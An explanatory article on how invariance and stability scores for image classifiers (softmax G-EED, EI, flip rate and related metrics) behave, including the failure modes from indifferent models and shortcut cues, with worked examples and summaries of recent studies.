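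Leaving out some of the transformations tends to lower the score. If a tester used only two of the four rotations in the example, chosen at random, the model would give the same prediction for both in a third of cases, and the deviation would be zero. In the other cases it would be 0.102, so the average would be 0.068. Softmax G-EED is therefore comparable between models only if the tester used the same transformations for both, and preferably the same classes.

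### The experiments on rotated digits

Kvinge and colleagues tested the scores on rotated MNIST, a set of handwritten digits turned by random angles. They used the group C8, which consists of eight rotations spaced 45 degrees apart. They left out the digit 9 because it resembles an upside-down 6, and put a circular mask over each image so that rotation would not create empty corners. Four of the rotations (45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees) require interpolation, so some of the measured deviation may come from the resulting blur.

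Kvinge and colleagues compared two kinds of convolutional network, an ordinary one and one with layers designed to be equivariant to the eight rotations. Each network had six blocks of layers. The researchers trained ten networks of each kind on randomly rotated digits, and all of them exceeded 98 per cent accuracy on the test set. They computed each score from 50 randomly chosen images and found that adding more did not substantially change the results.

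Besides softmax G-EED, they measured the internal features, meaning the activations just before the final classifying layer. This version is the latent space G-EED:

latent space G-EED = (average distance between the features of gx and the orbit's mean features) / M

M is the average distance between the features of different images. Dividing by M keeps the score from depending on the scale of the features. Without this division, doubling every feature and halving the weights of the final layer would double the score but leave the model's predictions unchanged.

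The rotation-equivariant networks were modestly more invariant than the ordinary ones by both the softmax and latent scores. The gap was much larger in a third test, which checked whether rotating the image rotated the convolutional layers' activations to match. Ordinary networks improved only slightly on this test, at the start of training, while their softmax and latent scores kept improving. Kvinge and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks acquire invariance mainly in their final layers, not by making each layer equivariant.

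The ranking also depended on the choice of distance. With cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two feature vectors and ignores their lengths, the ordinary networks had the better latent score. Before division by M, the equivariant networks had the better score. One explanation Kvinge and colleagues offer is that the equivariant networks packed each orbit more tightly, while the ordinary networks spread different images further apart.

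They found a similar disagreement in a test on aerial photographs of nine classes of ship. Four network designs had more invariant features when trained from scratch than when first trained on ImageNet, although the pretrained versions tended to be slightly more accurate. The softmax scores showed no such clear pattern.

### Why untrained networks looked the most invariant

The most important result came from networks with random settings that had never been trained. Kvinge and colleagues compared them with the two trained kinds on ordinary digits and on less familiar images, including noisy, blurred and inverted digits, characters from other scripts, and greyscale photographs. The two scores put the networks in different orders:

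| Score | Most invariant | Middle | Least invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax G-EED | Untrained | Trained, equivariant | Trained, ordinary |
| Latent space G-EED | Trained, equivariant | Trained, ordinary | Untrained |

The untrained networks were far more invariant than networks designed for rotation when measured by softmax G-EED, but much less invariant than either kind of trained network when measured by the latent score.

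Kvinge and colleagues suspect that an untrained network's predictions barely change under rotation because they barely change between any two images. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits both results. A network that gives every image nearly equal class probabilities has a softmax G-EED close to zero. The latent score divides by the distance between different images, so mapping all images to nearly the same place does not improve the score.

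An invented example with two classes and eight rotations shows how large the effect can be:

| | Probability of the correct class | Softmax G-EED |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.51 at four rotations, 0.49 at the other four | 0.0002 |
| Trained network | 0.99 at seven rotations, 0.60 at one | 0.090 |

The trained network classifies every rotation correctly, while the untrained one changes its predicted class and is wrong at half of the rotations. Yet the untrained network's deviation is about 450 times smaller. Softmax G-EED measures how far the probabilities move, and a tiny movement can change the predicted class if the probabilities are nearly equal.

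Deng and colleagues object to divergence measures because of this weakness, which makes uncertain models look stable. It also lets a developer improve the score without changing any predicted class. In the four-rotation example, doubling the softmax temperature changes the prediction (0.9, 0.1) to (0.75, 0.25) and leaves (0.5, 0.5) as it is, which lowers the deviation from 0.102 to 0.034.

The opposite extreme, a network that is certain every image shows a cow, also has a deviation of zero. The score can't distinguish a network that ignores the image in either way from one that recognizes the object.

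### A whole model can be invariant when its parts are not

The digit experiments found different degrees of invariance in the features and the predictions. Kvinge and colleagues give the theoretical background in a proposition about a model made of two parts, a feature extractor followed by a classifier:

1. The whole model can be invariant even if neither part is.
2. If the feature extractor is invariant, the whole model is invariant.

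They prove the first statement with a small example. The input is a pair of numbers, and the transformation swaps them. The extractor doubles the first number. The classifier then adds this doubled value to twice the second number and divides the sum by four.

| Input | After the extractor | Final output |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 8) | (8, 8) | (8 + 16) / 4 = 6 |
| (8, 4) | (16, 4) | (16 + 8) / 4 = 6 |

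The final output is always the average of the two inputs, so swapping them never changes it. Swapping them does change the features, and swapping the classifier's own inputs would change its output, but these two asymmetries cancel in the full model.

If the features are identical for every rotation, the classifier receives the same input each time and makes the same prediction. Nearly invariant features do not guarantee nearly invariant predictions, though, because a later layer can amplify small differences in the features.

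A softmax G-EED of zero is therefore no evidence that the features are invariant. This matters when the features are reused for another task with a new classifier, because the cancellation may depend on the original classifier.

Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, built a convolutional network whose features consist of four blocks, one for each quarter-turn. Rotating the image by a quarter-turn moves the contents of each block to the next. The final layer normally gives each block its own weights. When they replaced these weights with their average, the layer in effect summed the four blocks, so the order of the blocks no longer affected the output. The predictions became invariant to quarter-turns even though the features still changed.

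Averaged across nine datasets, the change lowered accuracy by 9.19 percentage points in networks trained from scratch and 4.90 points in networks pretrained on ImageNet, compared with using separate weights. The researchers did not retrain the final layer after averaging its weights, which might explain some of the loss. But networks trained from the start with an invariant final stage also scored 4.97 points lower than those that kept orientation information.

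Most of the nine datasets contain photographs of subjects that usually appear upright, such as pets and aircraft, so orientation can help identify the object. A deviation of zero is not always the best target for such images. If a camera always films upright scenes, a developer who forces the score to zero may sacrifice accuracy for unnecessary stability.

### Transformations that the score can't cover

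Kvinge and colleagues list several limits of G-EED. The tester needs a known group of transformations, and many changes that matter in practice don't come from one. Their main example is replacing the background of a photograph. There is no fixed list of backgrounds to average over, and no rule for combining two replacements into a third. Rescaling doesn't come from a group either, because it can't be undone.

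A tester can still apply the softmax formula to any finite set of versions. For a cow pasted onto ten backgrounds, the average KL divergence from the mean prediction is still a Jensen–Shannon divergence. But the result describes only those ten backgrounds, and a different ten could give a very different score. A low deviation under rotation gives no information about backgrounds, since every member of the orbit has the same background.

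The group also has to preserve the right answer. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) states that if the true label probabilities are the same for every version of an input, the best possible predictions are also the same across the orbit, so any spread is an error. The theorem doesn't apply when the true probabilities differ. For example, a classifier that correctly reads an upside-down 6 as a 9 has a high deviation without making a mistake.

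To test internal layers, the tester must also know how the activations should change when the image rotates. Kvinge and colleagues assumed that the activations of ordinary networks rotate in the same way as the image, and called for a method without this assumption. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) proposes one that checks whether the activations for the original and rotated images determine each other, without specifying how.

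One of their examples is a filter that detects vertical edges by subtracting the brightness on one side from that on the other. Rotating the image by a half-turn rotates the filter's output and reverses its sign. The filter is equivariant to half-turns, but a score that corrects only for the rotation would show a large error. Their method detects the relation between the two outputs. It can rule out exact equivariance but can't prove it, because two sets of activations can determine each other without following the rules of the group.

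### Related scores in recent work

Lin and colleagues list softmax G-EED among the existing output-level metrics, but recent papers on equivariance seem to use closely related metrics more often. These metrics differ in what they compare, so their values are not interchangeable.

*Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) presents a way to adjust how strictly a network follows a symmetry. It measures "invariance error", the average KL divergence from the prediction on the original image to the prediction on a transformed one, without using an orbit mean. The paper also reports accuracy on both the original and the transformed images. This helps because a network that gave every image the same flat prediction would have zero invariance error but low accuracy.

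*Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) defines an "empirical equivariance defect", which replaces KL divergence with the squared distance between the output on the transformed image and the output that equivariance would require. It does not use an orbit mean either.

Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, do average over the orbit, but they average the raw scores before applying softmax. They also reverse the KL divergence, putting the averaged prediction first. Their score therefore has no upper limit, since a single prediction that gives almost no probability to a likely class can make it very large.

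They used it to study networks trained on rotated images. Averaging a network's weights over the last part of training generally improves its predictions, and they asked whether it also makes those predictions more equivariant than this improvement alone would explain. Their theory predicts that it does for very wide networks under certain conditions. In an artificial task with a known solution, the extra gain in equivariance appeared for every group they tried, but it shrank as the number of rotations grew.

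Applied to the photograph with predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), the four scores give different values:

| Score | What it compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax G-EED | Each prediction with the orbit's mean | 0.102 |
| Huang and colleagues | The prediction from averaged raw scores with each prediction | 0.112 |
| Invariance error, original at 0° | The original prediction with each prediction in the orbit | 0.184 |
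| Invariance error, original at 90° | The same | 0.255 |
| Empirical equivariance defect | The same, by squared distance | 0.160 |

Like EI, the invariance error depends on which image the tester chooses as the original. To interpret a "KL invariance score of 0.18", a reader needs to know which predictions the tester compared, in which order, and over which transformations.

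## Comparing the scores and ruling out stability from indifference

A classifier that ignores its input is perfectly stable. To see how such a model scores, suppose a tester runs two classifiers on 100 photographs, 50 of cows and 50 of horses, with each photograph shown upright and rotated 180 degrees.

Model A gives cow a probability of 0.99 and horse 0.01 whatever the picture shows, so it is right on all the cows and wrong on all the horses. Model B responds to the picture, always with a confidence of 0.8. It classifies 90 photographs correctly when they are upright but only 80 after a half-turn, which makes 12 right answers wrong and 2 wrong answers right. The baseline for relative corruption error is a hypothetical model whose error rises from 30 to 45 per cent.

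| Score | Model A | Model B | Better by this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, upright | 50% | 90% | B |
| Accuracy, turned | 50% | 80% | B |
| Accuracy drop | 0 points | 10 points | A |
| Relative corruption error, one severity | 0% | 67% | A |
| Flip rate | 0% | 14% | A |
| EI | 0.99 | 0.69 | A |
| Softmax G-EED | 0 | 0.027 nats | A |

All five stability scores rank model A first, although tossing a coin would classify the photographs about as well.

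Model B's error rises by 10 points and the baseline's by 15, a ratio of 67 per cent. With only two classes, each of the 14 changes in correctness is also a change of predicted class, so the flip rate is 14 per cent. The other 86 pairs each have an EI of 0.8, so the average EI over all pairs is 0.86 × 0.8 = 0.69. On the 14 flipped photographs, the predictions are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), with a mean of (0.5, 0.5). Each lies 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.193 nats from that mean, so the average divergence over all pairs is 0.14 × 0.193 = 0.027 nats.

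The next table explains why model A does so well.

| Score | Needs | Ignores | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | Labels | Changes that cancel out; confidence | Errors that don't increase, however many there were at the start |
| Relative corruption error | Labels, a baseline model, graded severities | The same | Losing less accuracy than the baseline |
| Flip rate | Predicted classes | Correctness; confidence | Repeating the same class |
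| EI | Predicted classes and confidences | Correctness; the other probabilities | Repeating the same class confidently |
| Softmax G-EED | All class probabilities, a set of transformations | Correctness; whether the predicted class changed | Probabilities that stay still, even if they are flat |

A constant output satisfies every entry in the last column, so combining several stability scores doesn't solve the problem. The tester needs a different kind of measurement.

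### Accuracy in each class

Accuracy is enough to detect model A's failure here because the classes are balanced. If 90 of the 100 photographs showed cows, the same model would be 90 per cent accurate. The tester should therefore report accuracy for each class separately. Model A's accuracy is 100 per cent for cows and 0 per cent for horses, whatever the mixture.

The share of images that a model gets right in every orientation is also useful. It is 78 per cent for model B and 50 per cent for model A. Unlike the accuracy drop, this share falls both when a model is wrong and when it is unstable.

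Stability can still help indicate whether an answer is correct in models that do respond to the image. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that stable answers were more likely to be right, and they could use the stability of small open models to predict which answers of larger closed models were correct. NaturalBench pairs each question with two images that have different answers, so a model that ignores the image can be right for only one of them.

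### Spread across different images

Without labels, a tester can still check whether the predictions vary from one image to another. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) calls this property dispersity. A tester can measure it by averaging the predicted probabilities over all images and taking the entropy of the result. This entropy is 0.056 nats for model A. If model B's errors fall equally on cows and horses, its entropy is 0.693 nats, the maximum for two classes.

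Entropy alone misses a different kind of indifference. A model that outputs (0.5, 0.5) for every image also reaches 0.693. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions fixes this:

| Model | Entropy of the mean prediction | Average entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, always (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Always (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| B | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |

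This is the softmax G-EED formula applied to different images instead of different versions of one image. A good classifier has a small spread within each orbit and a large spread between images. For model B, the spread within orbits is 14 per cent of the spread between images (0.027/0.193). For model A, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined, so the tester can tell that the perfect stability score is uninformative.

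Kvinge and colleagues apply the same reasoning to internal features. They imagine two networks that place the rotated copies of a handwritten 4 equally far from the copies' average position. In the first network, other digits lie among the copies, while in the second, the other digits lie far away. They argue that the second network should usually count as more invariant, so their latent score divides by the distance between different images.

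Deng, Tu and colleagues also tested the nuclear norm, which combines confidence and spread. It is the sum of the singular values of a table of predictions with one row per image and one column per class. The singular values measure how strongly the rows vary in independent directions. Rescaled to a maximum of 1, the nuclear norm is 0.80 for model B and 0.70 for model A. Across the collections of models they ranked, its rank correlation with accuracy averaged 0.88, compared with 0.66 for average confidence.

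But the nuclear norm still depends on confidence. If model B made the same predictions with a confidence of 0.6, its nuclear norm would fall to 0.60, below model A's.

A small spread isn't always a fault, either. If nearly every photograph shows a cow, a good classifier will nearly always predict "cow". On iWildCam, a wildlife photograph dataset in which some species are much more common than others, models whose mean prediction had higher entropy tended to be worse (rank correlation −0.42). The tester should therefore compare the predicted class shares with the shares expected in use, not with an even split.

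### Changes that should alter the answer

The most direct check for indifference is to change the image so that the right answer changes. Model A still predicts "cow" when a horse replaces the cow.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, worked out which errors such edits can reveal. They studied vision-language models that read values from charts. Redrawing a chart in another style should not change the answer, but a model that misreads every style in the same way passes this test. Editing the chart's data changes the right answer by a known amount, so the tester can check, without knowing the right answer, whether the model's answer changes by that amount.

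Suppose the true value is 10. The table shows three systematic errors and two edits.

| Error | Multiply the data by 3 | Add 5 to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every value, reads 20 | Reads 60, expected 60: missed | Reads 30, expected 25: caught |
| Adds 5 to every value, reads 15 | Reads 35, expected 45: caught | Reads 20, expected 20: missed |
| Always reads 20 | Reads 20, expected 60: caught | Reads 20, expected 25: caught |

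An edit misses an error when applying them in either order gives the same result. Doubling and then tripling is the same as tripling and then doubling, so the first edit, tripling, can't reveal an error of doubling. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that the two edits together catch every error that multiplies the right answer by one constant and adds another. Style changes don't alter the right answer, so they miss all these errors, no matter how many are used. In their experiments, the data edits flagged 54 per cent of the wrong answers that had looked reliable under restyling. Combining them with the restyling score caught no more.

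Class labels are harder. A classifier that calls every cow a horse and every horse a cow is always wrong, yet its predictions are well spread and change whenever someone swaps one animal for the other. Khanbayov and Kurban show that swapping two labels can never reveal a consistent confusion between them. With six categories, moving every label one place along works better, and on 150 charts it flagged 66 cases, compared with 8 for a swap.

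A test of responsiveness can't replace a measure of accuracy, because a model's answers can change when they should and still be wrong. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested several models on pairs of opposite questions about visual illusions. GPT-5 gave opposite answers, as it should, on 92 per cent of the pairs, but both answers were right on only 61 per cent.

The edit should also resemble the transformation to which the model is claimed to be invariant. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) examined models that solve problems on graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. The pieces attached to graphs during training never changed the answer, so a model could succeed by responding less to any attachment. For one model, tests with answer-changing edits to the original part of the graph showed no loss of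 response. The paper therefore recommends testing with attachments that do change the answer.

The equivalent test for rotation uses rotations that change the correct answer, such as turning a 6 into a 9, or rotating a picture of an arrow and asking which way it points. A model that has learned to disregard orientation may fail this test even if its prediction changes when a horse replaces a cow.

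If no edit produces a clear new answer, the tester can delete the part of the image needed to answer the question, as a control in *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026) does. The model's support for the correct answer should then fall.

Results should report invariance and sensitivity together. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this for models that score how well a caption fits an image. It measures how much the score changes when the caption is reworded without changing its meaning, and how much the score drops when the caption names a wrong object, colour or number. A model that gave every caption the same score would have a perfect invariance error of zero, but its average drop would also be zero.

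### ViewDiag and answers that are consistent but wrong

Bhat and Yamasaki (2026), in *Consistent Yet Wrong*, looked for this kind of indifference in vision-language models that estimate distances. They built a benchmark called ViewDiag to test the common inference that a model understands the geometry of a scene if its distance estimate stays the same across several camera positions.

Each question marks two regions in a picture and asks how many metres apart they are. The same two regions appear in 2 to 10 views, which form a track. The camera moves but the distance stays the same, so a good model should give the same answer for every view. Bhat and Yamasaki calculated the true distances from depth data and discarded regions that were too small, had unreliable depth or varied too much between views.

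ViewDiag has 1,308 questions in 176 tracks from 80 scenes. Of these questions, 941 come from Hypersim (computer-generated interiors), 72 from ScanNet (real interiors) and 295 from KITTI360 (outdoor driving scenes).

The models included five families of general vision-language model (Qwen2-VL, InternVL3, MiniCPM-V, LLaVA and VILA). They also included SpatialRGPT, which specialises in spatial questions, and DepthLM, a vision-language model adapted to estimate depth. For comparison, Bhat and Yamasaki used ZoeDepth, which estimates depth without language.

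They measured the average error and how concentrated each model's answers were. Top-1 mass is the share of questions that receive the model's most common answer. Effective support is one divided by the sum of the squared shares of all answers, so a model that gives four answers equally often has an effective support of 4.

| Model | Average error (95% interval) | Top-1 mass | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|
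| ZoeDepth | 4.59 m (4.07 to 5.09) | 1% | 450 |
| DepthLM | 5.77 m (5.19 to 6.38) | 4% | 147 |
| InternVL3-8B | 6.22 m (5.57 to 6.82) | 19% | 12 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 6.40 m (5.74 to 7.06) | 30% | 7.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.42 m (5.78 to 7.02) | 40% | 7.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 7.79 m (7.11 to 8.51) | 56% | 3.2 |

LLaVA gave the same distance for more than half of the questions, even though the questions range from objects in a room to objects along a road. SpatialRGPT, which specialises in spatial questions, had an average error of 7.54 metres and was no more accurate than the best general models. VILA's average error was 15.14 metres, but multiplying all its answers by one fitted number reduced this to 6.84, which suggests that much of its error came from a wrong overall scale.

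Errors were largest on outdoor scenes. On the outdoor KITTI360 dataset, Qwen2-VL-7B was wrong by an average of 16.57 metres and ZoeDepth by 8.10 metres, while MiniCPM-V-4.5 was wrong by 0.58 metres on the indoor ScanNet dataset.

These results are good evidence that several models rely heavily on a few answers. They are weaker evidence about stability across views, because top-1 mass and effective support pool all the questions instead of comparing answers within each track. Number format may also explain part of the gap, since ZoeDepth calculates distances that rarely repeat exactly, while a language model may round to "2 metres". A baseline that always gave the median distance would help show how much the image improves the models' answers, but the main results don't include one.

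### Collapsed decisions and collapsed representations

Bhat and Yamasaki then examined where the repeated answers came from. For each of three models, they took 512 pairs of different views that received the same answer, after grouping answers into steps of 0.1 metres. They compared the model's internal activations for the two views and distinguished two patterns:

- In decision collapse, the activations differ noticeably but lead to the same answer.
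- In representation collapse, the activations are almost identical.

Qwen2-VL-7B and DepthLM showed decision collapse on all 512 pairs, and SpatialRGPT showed representation collapse on all 512. In decision collapse, the activations still differ between views, so retraining the last stage might be enough to fix the model. In representation collapse, the activations are almost identical, so the useful information may already be missing.

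"Collapse" is a misleading name for the first pattern when the answer is correct, because a model that understood the scene perfectly would also process two views differently and report the same distance. DepthLM shows the pattern on every pair, yet it has the lowest average error of the language-based models. The internal comparison therefore can't identify a fault without the error on the same pairs.

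The study covers one task, estimating the distance between two marked regions, on three datasets. The results don't establish how common the problem is in image classification or in newer, larger models. The internal comparison requires access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give for closed models.

### What to report, with confidence intervals

A report on stability should give each class's accuracy before and after the transformation, the flip rate, the spread of predictions across images, and the model's response to at least one change that should alter the answer. If people will act on the model's probabilities, EI or softmax G-EED is also worth reporting, preferably computed after calibration. An accurate model that relies on a shortcut can still do well on all of these measures.

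Each number also needs a confidence interval. These are the 95 per cent intervals for the two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, upright | 40% to 60% | 83% to 94% |
| Accuracy, turned | 40% to 60% | 71% to 87% |
| Right in both orientations | 40% to 60% | 69% to 85% |
| Flip rate | 0% to 4% | 9% to 22% |
| Accuracy drop | −4 to 4 points | 3 to 17 points |

The intervals for the percentages are Wilson intervals, a standard method that also works close to 0 and 100 per cent. Model B's interval for the accuracy drop comes from the paired calculation, with a standard error of √(14 − 10²/100)/100, or 3.6 points. For EI and softmax G-EED, the tester can use the bootstrap, drawing many new samples of 100 images from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score each time.

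The bootstrap fails when no prediction changes, because every resample of model A's results also has a flip rate of zero and the interval would run from 0 to 0. The Wilson interval shows that 100 images without a flip are still compatible with a true flip rate of nearly 4 per cent. Model A's interval for the accuracy drop follows from this, since accuracy can't rise or fall by more than the flip rate.

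If the data contain several views of one scene, as in ViewDiag, the tester should resample whole scenes, just as with several copies of one image.

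## Why stable predictions do not show which features a model uses

Checks for indifference catch a model that ignores the picture. They don't catch a model that recognises cows by the grass around them, because its predictions do vary from one picture to the next. Such a model can also be perfectly stable under rotation, for a simple reason:

1. A quarter-turn moves the green pixels in a photograph but does not change how many there are.
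2. Suppose the model's output depends only on the amount of green. Two images with the same amount then get the same probabilities.
3. The photograph and its rotated copy have the same amount of green, so the model gives them the same probabilities.

In symbols, let c(x) be the value of the cue in image x, and let h be the rule that turns this value into probabilities, so that the model is f(x) = h(c(x)). If c(gx) = c(x) for every transformation g, then:

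f(gx) = h(c(gx)) = h(c(x)) = f(x)

None of the predictions change, so the accuracy drop, flip rate and softmax G-EED are zero. Relative corruption error is also zero, as long as the baseline loses some accuracy. EI equals the model's mean confidence, as it does for any exactly invariant network.

The derivation works for any property that the transformation leaves unchanged. If c(x) describes the animal's shape regardless of its orientation, the model gets the same zeros, and its EI again equals its mean confidence.

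### A thousand photographs of cows and camels

Suppose a test set contains 500 cows and 500 camels, and 95 per cent of the animals stand on their usual background.

| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cows | 475 | 25 |
| Camels | 25 | 475 |

One model predicts "cow" whenever the background is green and "camel" otherwise. It is right on the 950 usual photographs and wrong on the 50 unusual ones. The other model uses the animal's shape and misclassifies 25 cows and 25 camels, perhaps because they are far away or half hidden. Both models have a confidence of 0.95 on every photograph, and rotating a photograph by a quarter-turn changes neither model's output.

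| Score | Background model | Shape model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, upright | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy, turned | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy on cows and on camels | 95% each | 95% each |
| Accuracy drop | 0 points | 0 points |
| Relative corruption error | 0% | 0% |
| Flip rate | 0% | 0% |
| EI | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Softmax G-EED | 0 nats | 0 nats |
| Spread across different images | 0.495 nats | 0.495 nats |

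The last row is the check for indifference, which both models pass equally well because each predicts "cow" for half of the photographs. Calibration and EI's correlation with accuracy don't distinguish the models either, since both are well calibrated and equally accurate.

The difference affects accuracy when the animals appear against different backgrounds. Given 100 photographs of cows on beaches, the background model would misclassify all of them, and the shape model would misclassify about five.

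### Equal scores and identical outputs

The two models have equal scores, but their outputs are not identical. Suppose 2 of the shape model's 50 errors fall on the unusual photographs:

| | Background model | Shape model |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 950 usual photographs | 950 | 902 |
| Right on the 50 unusual photographs | 0 | 48 |

The models disagree on 96 photographs. This disagreement doesn't appear in the stability scores because each score is an average over the whole set, with no comparison between kinds of image. The existing predictions are enough to tell the models apart if one sorts the photographs by background.

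Without the 50 unusual photographs, every cow in the test stands on grass and every camel on sand, so the cue always coincides with the core feature. If the shape model also makes no mistakes on the remaining images, the two models give the same probabilities on every image. Any score computed from those probabilities, with or without labels, must then be the same for both models.

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) apply this argument to chest X-rays. They start with networks that detected a viral infection partly from laterality markers, the labels that identify the left and right sides of the body. Those networks lost about half of their performance at new hospitals, where the markers no longer matched the diagnosis, so ordinary testing exposed the shortcut.

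They then consider a cue that matches the diagnosis everywhere, such as the way staff position ill and healthy patients. Testing at one more hospital exposes the shortcut only if positioning does not match disease there; otherwise, the new results add nothing.

Rotating a photograph does not separate the cue from the core feature. Rotating the 950 usual photographs produces a test set of 3,800 pictures, none of which shows a cow on sand.

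For the X-rays, one patient who is ill but positioned like a healthy person could show whether the model uses signs of illness or positioning. If ordinary data collection never includes such a patient, the tester has to edit an image or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Oh and Jin point out that either approach requires knowledge about the disease or the hospital that the test results don't provide.

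In a small test set, every object may appear against its usual background by chance. If one photograph in 1,000 has an unusual background, a random test set of 1,000 has about a 37 per cent chance of containing none. One or two such photographs hardly help, because they barely affect the averages.

### A classifier that uses only the power spectrum

Properties other than colour can also stay the same when an image is transformed. As an example of full invariance to shifts, Azulay and Weiss describe a classifier that uses only an image's power spectrum.

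Any image is a sum of wave patterns, which look like soft stripes of various widths and directions. The power spectrum records the strength of each pattern but not the position of its light and dark stripes. A cyclic shift moves the stripes without changing their strength, so the power spectrum stays the same.

The table shows this for rows of four pixels. The last column lists the strengths of the four patterns in units of 10,000, starting with the overall brightness.

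| Content | Pixels | Power spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| A dark pixel in a bright row | 100, 100, 100, 0 | 9, 1, 1, 1 |
| The same row after a cyclic shift | 0, 100, 100, 100 | 9, 1, 1, 1 |
| A bright pixel in a dim row | 150, 50, 50, 50 | 9, 1, 1, 1 |

The classifier gives all three rows the same prediction. It is perfectly stable under cyclic shifts, but it can't distinguish a dark spot from a bright one. It might still do well on the cows and camels without locating an animal, because grass usually has more fine detail than smooth sand, and this difference would appear in the power spectrum.

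The classifier's stability is limited to cyclic shifts. A crop shift brings new content into the picture, which changes the spectrum. A quarter-turn swaps horizontal and vertical stripes, so the classifier may be unstable under rotation.

### Which shortcuts a rotation exposes

The argument fails if the transformation changes the cue. Rotating a whole photograph moves the animal and the background together, so the background colour stays the same, but the rotation may change a cue based on position.

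Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network on drawings of stars and moons. Stars appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. Moons also had fewer white pixels. At least three rules therefore fit the training data: location, number of white pixels, and shape. The network learned the location rule, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers controlled for location.

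Geometric tests would affect the three rules differently:

| Rule | Quarter-turn | Half-turn | Shrinking the picture within its frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Every prediction changes | Stable | Stable |
| Number of white pixels | Stable | Stable | Stars become "moons" |
| Shape | Stable | Stable | Stable |

A quarter-turn moves a star from the top right to the top left, where the training images had moons. A half-turn moves it to the bottom left, where the training images also had stars, so a tester who used only half-turns would miss the location shortcut. Any test that used only rotations would miss the pixel-count shortcut, because these turns don't change the number of pixels in the shape.

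D'Ambruoso, Gramegna and colleagues (2026), in *Invariance can prevent overfitting and shortcut learning in Quantum Neural Networks*, tested this by simulating four small quantum neural networks, which process images through operations on quantum bits. By design, only two of the networks were exactly invariant to quarter-turns and mirroring (the group D4).

The images measured 16 by 16 pixels and showed handwritten digits, simple shapes, galaxies or red blood cells, always in random orientations. Each network learned to distinguish two classes using 40 training images, or 20 for the simple shapes. The researchers added a cue to every training image. One cue was a small watermark, placed in one corner for one class and a quarter-turn away for the other. Another was a bright mark in the centre for one class and in all four corners for the other.

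- **Corner watermark.** The two ordinary networks were almost perfect while the watermark matched the class, but fell to chance when the researchers rotated or mirrored the marked images. The invariant networks couldn't tell the two watermarks apart, so they had to learn the content of the images.
- **Centre or corner mark.** Rotation and mirroring leave this mark unchanged. All four networks learned it, and all four fell to chance without it.

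The second result directly demonstrates the main argument, because the invariant networks were perfectly stable by construction and still relied on a shortcut. The networks were tiny, and the researchers ran the shortcut tests with only five random seeds, but the design mathematically guarantees invariance at any size.

The watermark result depends on both classes having a watermark that differed only in position. If only the cow photographs had one, a model using the rule "a watermark in any corner means cow" would give the same predictions after every quarter-turn. Cropping off the corners could expose that rule by removing the watermark, and so could a 45-degree rotation within the same frame. Whether a transformation exposes a shortcut depends on whether it changes the difference the model uses to tell the classes apart.

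Developers already use invariance to block cues of this kind. *Identifying Gems from Roman RAPIDly* (2026) describes a classifier for Roman space telescope images that averages its internal features over many rotations of each image to stop it from using spurious directional features in the training data. The averaging would not block a cue that rotation does not change, such as overall brightness.

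### Instability without a shortcut

An unstable prediction does not prove that a model uses a shortcut either. Azulay and Weiss traced the effect of one-pixel shifts on predictions to subsampling and to the narrow range of object positions and sizes in the training photographs. Both could make predictions unstable even in a network that relies entirely on an object's shape.

In another case, D'Ambruoso and colleagues trained one of the ordinary networks on upright digits without any added cue. It was more accurate than an invariant network on upright digits, but its accuracy fell to 64 per cent on rotated digits, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The network may have learned what the digits look like in only one orientation.

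A drop in accuracy after removing a suspected cue does not necessarily show that the model used that cue to tell the classes apart. On the galaxy images, removing the corner watermark also lowered the accuracy of the invariant networks, although they could not have used its position. The watermark made up a fifth of each image's total signal, measured by squared pixel values, and removing it shifted the outputs for both classes by almost the same amount. Moving the decision threshold by that amount restored the accuracy.

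In some settings, a drop does reveal a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) studied models that predict which of two search algorithms will do better on a problem. Both algorithms look for the lowest value of a function using only the order of the values they find, so stretching the values without changing their order changes neither the algorithms' behaviour nor the correct prediction.

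The stretching cut one model's R² from 0.85 to 0.23, where 1 is a perfect prediction. A model restricted to features that stretching can't change scored 0.45 both before and after. The first model had therefore relied on information that the algorithms don't use.

This inference is safer than it is for photographs because the stretching provably preserves everything the algorithms use. Rotating a photograph can blur it, cut off its corners or show the object in an unfamiliar position. For algorithms that use the values themselves, stretching can change the right answer, and Tanaka and colleagues accept that a drop is then ambiguous.

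### The claim that output-level metrics cannot detect shortcuts

Lin and colleagues, who introduced SEIS, write that the four stability scores "cannot distinguish whether stability arises from robust semantic representations or shortcut learning", citing Geirhos and colleagues. Their experiments measure how a network's activations respond to rotation, shifts and rescaling, but do not include a model with a known shortcut. The centre mark in the quantum experiment is closer to a direct test of whether a shortcut can produce stability.

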